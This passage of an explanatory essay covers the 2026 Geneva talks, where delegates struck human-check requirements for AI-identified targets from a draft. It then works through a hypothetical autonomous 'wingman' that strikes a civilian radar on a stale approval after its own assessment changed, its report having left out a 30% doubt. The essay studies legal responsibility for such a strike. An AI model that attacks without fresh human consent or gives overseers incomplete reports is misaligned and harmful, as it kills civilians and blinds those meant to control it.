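On the last day of talks in Geneva in early September 2026, US and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours in a closed session removing parts of a draft, according to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*. They removed requirements for weapons to work "predictably" and "reliably" and for users to consider ethics, as well as a rule that a person must check certain AI-identified military targets before a strike. Glavcom relies on the Washington Post, whose account came from three people familiar with the negotiations.

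A HARM crew or a Harop operator could probably have complied with the deleted check, but a Harpy that finds a target radar by itself could not have. The other deletions matter less for the Harpy than for machines that learn, because the Harpy follows fixed rules. However, the people near its target may still be hard to predict.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states decide by consensus. One government can therefore block a text, which gives others a reason to accept a weak draft. Glavcom reported that Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of the two powers' disproportionate influence. Richard Lennane, an ICRC legal adviser, pointed out that treaties on chemical weapons and landmines had changed how states fight.

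The September round thus produced a weaker, non-binding draft. It left the decision on a formal mandate to a meeting due in November. Such a mandate could lead to a binding agreement.

### Responsibility for a wrongful strike

Suppose the wingman in the valley had attacked at 14:01 under the approval given at 13:55 and killed three technicians in the building, which housed a civilian radar. The wingman cannot be held responsible for their deaths. The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so a machine cannot be a responsible link in it.

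A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, regardless of what its software did, and owes reparation if an attack broke the law. But an honest and reasonable mistake about a target may not be a violation. Individual guilt is harder to establish because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. In 2015, an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in an attack that involved no autonomous weapon. US Central Command disciplined 16 people but concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

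**The designer** let an old approval stand after a new assessment. This is a serious design fault but hardly a crime, unless the designer knew the likely result and hid it. Lawsuits are also difficult because, under the 1988 US Supreme Court decision *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor can escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about. The White House also wants to prevent companies from disabling or materially changing military AI without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that found the fault would have to report it, and if officials then kept the wingman flying, much of the responsibility would move to them.

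**The person who set the level of autonomy** allowed the wingman to attack without another check. The Department of Defense requires people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to use "appropriate care". The planner's responsibility depends on what testing had revealed. If the planner knew that assessments often changed when the camera first got a clear view, allowing an attack without another check was careless. If testers had never examined that situation, some of the blame belongs to them and to whoever accepted their report.

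**The mission commander** approved the attack on a report that left out the 30% doubt. The law judges commanders on the information they reasonably had at the time, so the approval at 13:55 was probably lawful. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but that doctrine is hard to apply here because a machine cannot commit a crime. Just Security raises a similar doubt about the commander who approved the attack on the tank formation. However, a commander who knowingly sent a weapon that could not tell military from civilian radars would be directly responsible for that decision.

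The approver is the easiest person to blame because the record contains their name and the time of approval. If the wingman had asked the flight lead for consent at 14:01 and displayed the new estimate of 40%, approval would be hard to excuse. If the display still read "missile unit" and the lead had only a few seconds to decide, the lead would have been in a similar position to the Patriot crew in the Tornado case, whom Central Command cleared of negligence.

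Critics call this a responsibility gap. Judging by Kunduz, part of the gap exists even without autonomous weapons, because criminal law treats mistakes differently from intended harm. Autonomy can widen it by dividing one decision among people who each know only part of the situation. Better records would help investigators assign blame for negligence and find any design fault, even if the records revealed no crime. The Senate bill that Liang describes would require systems to keep the data and logic behind each target selection, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. Investigators of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown did not have such records.
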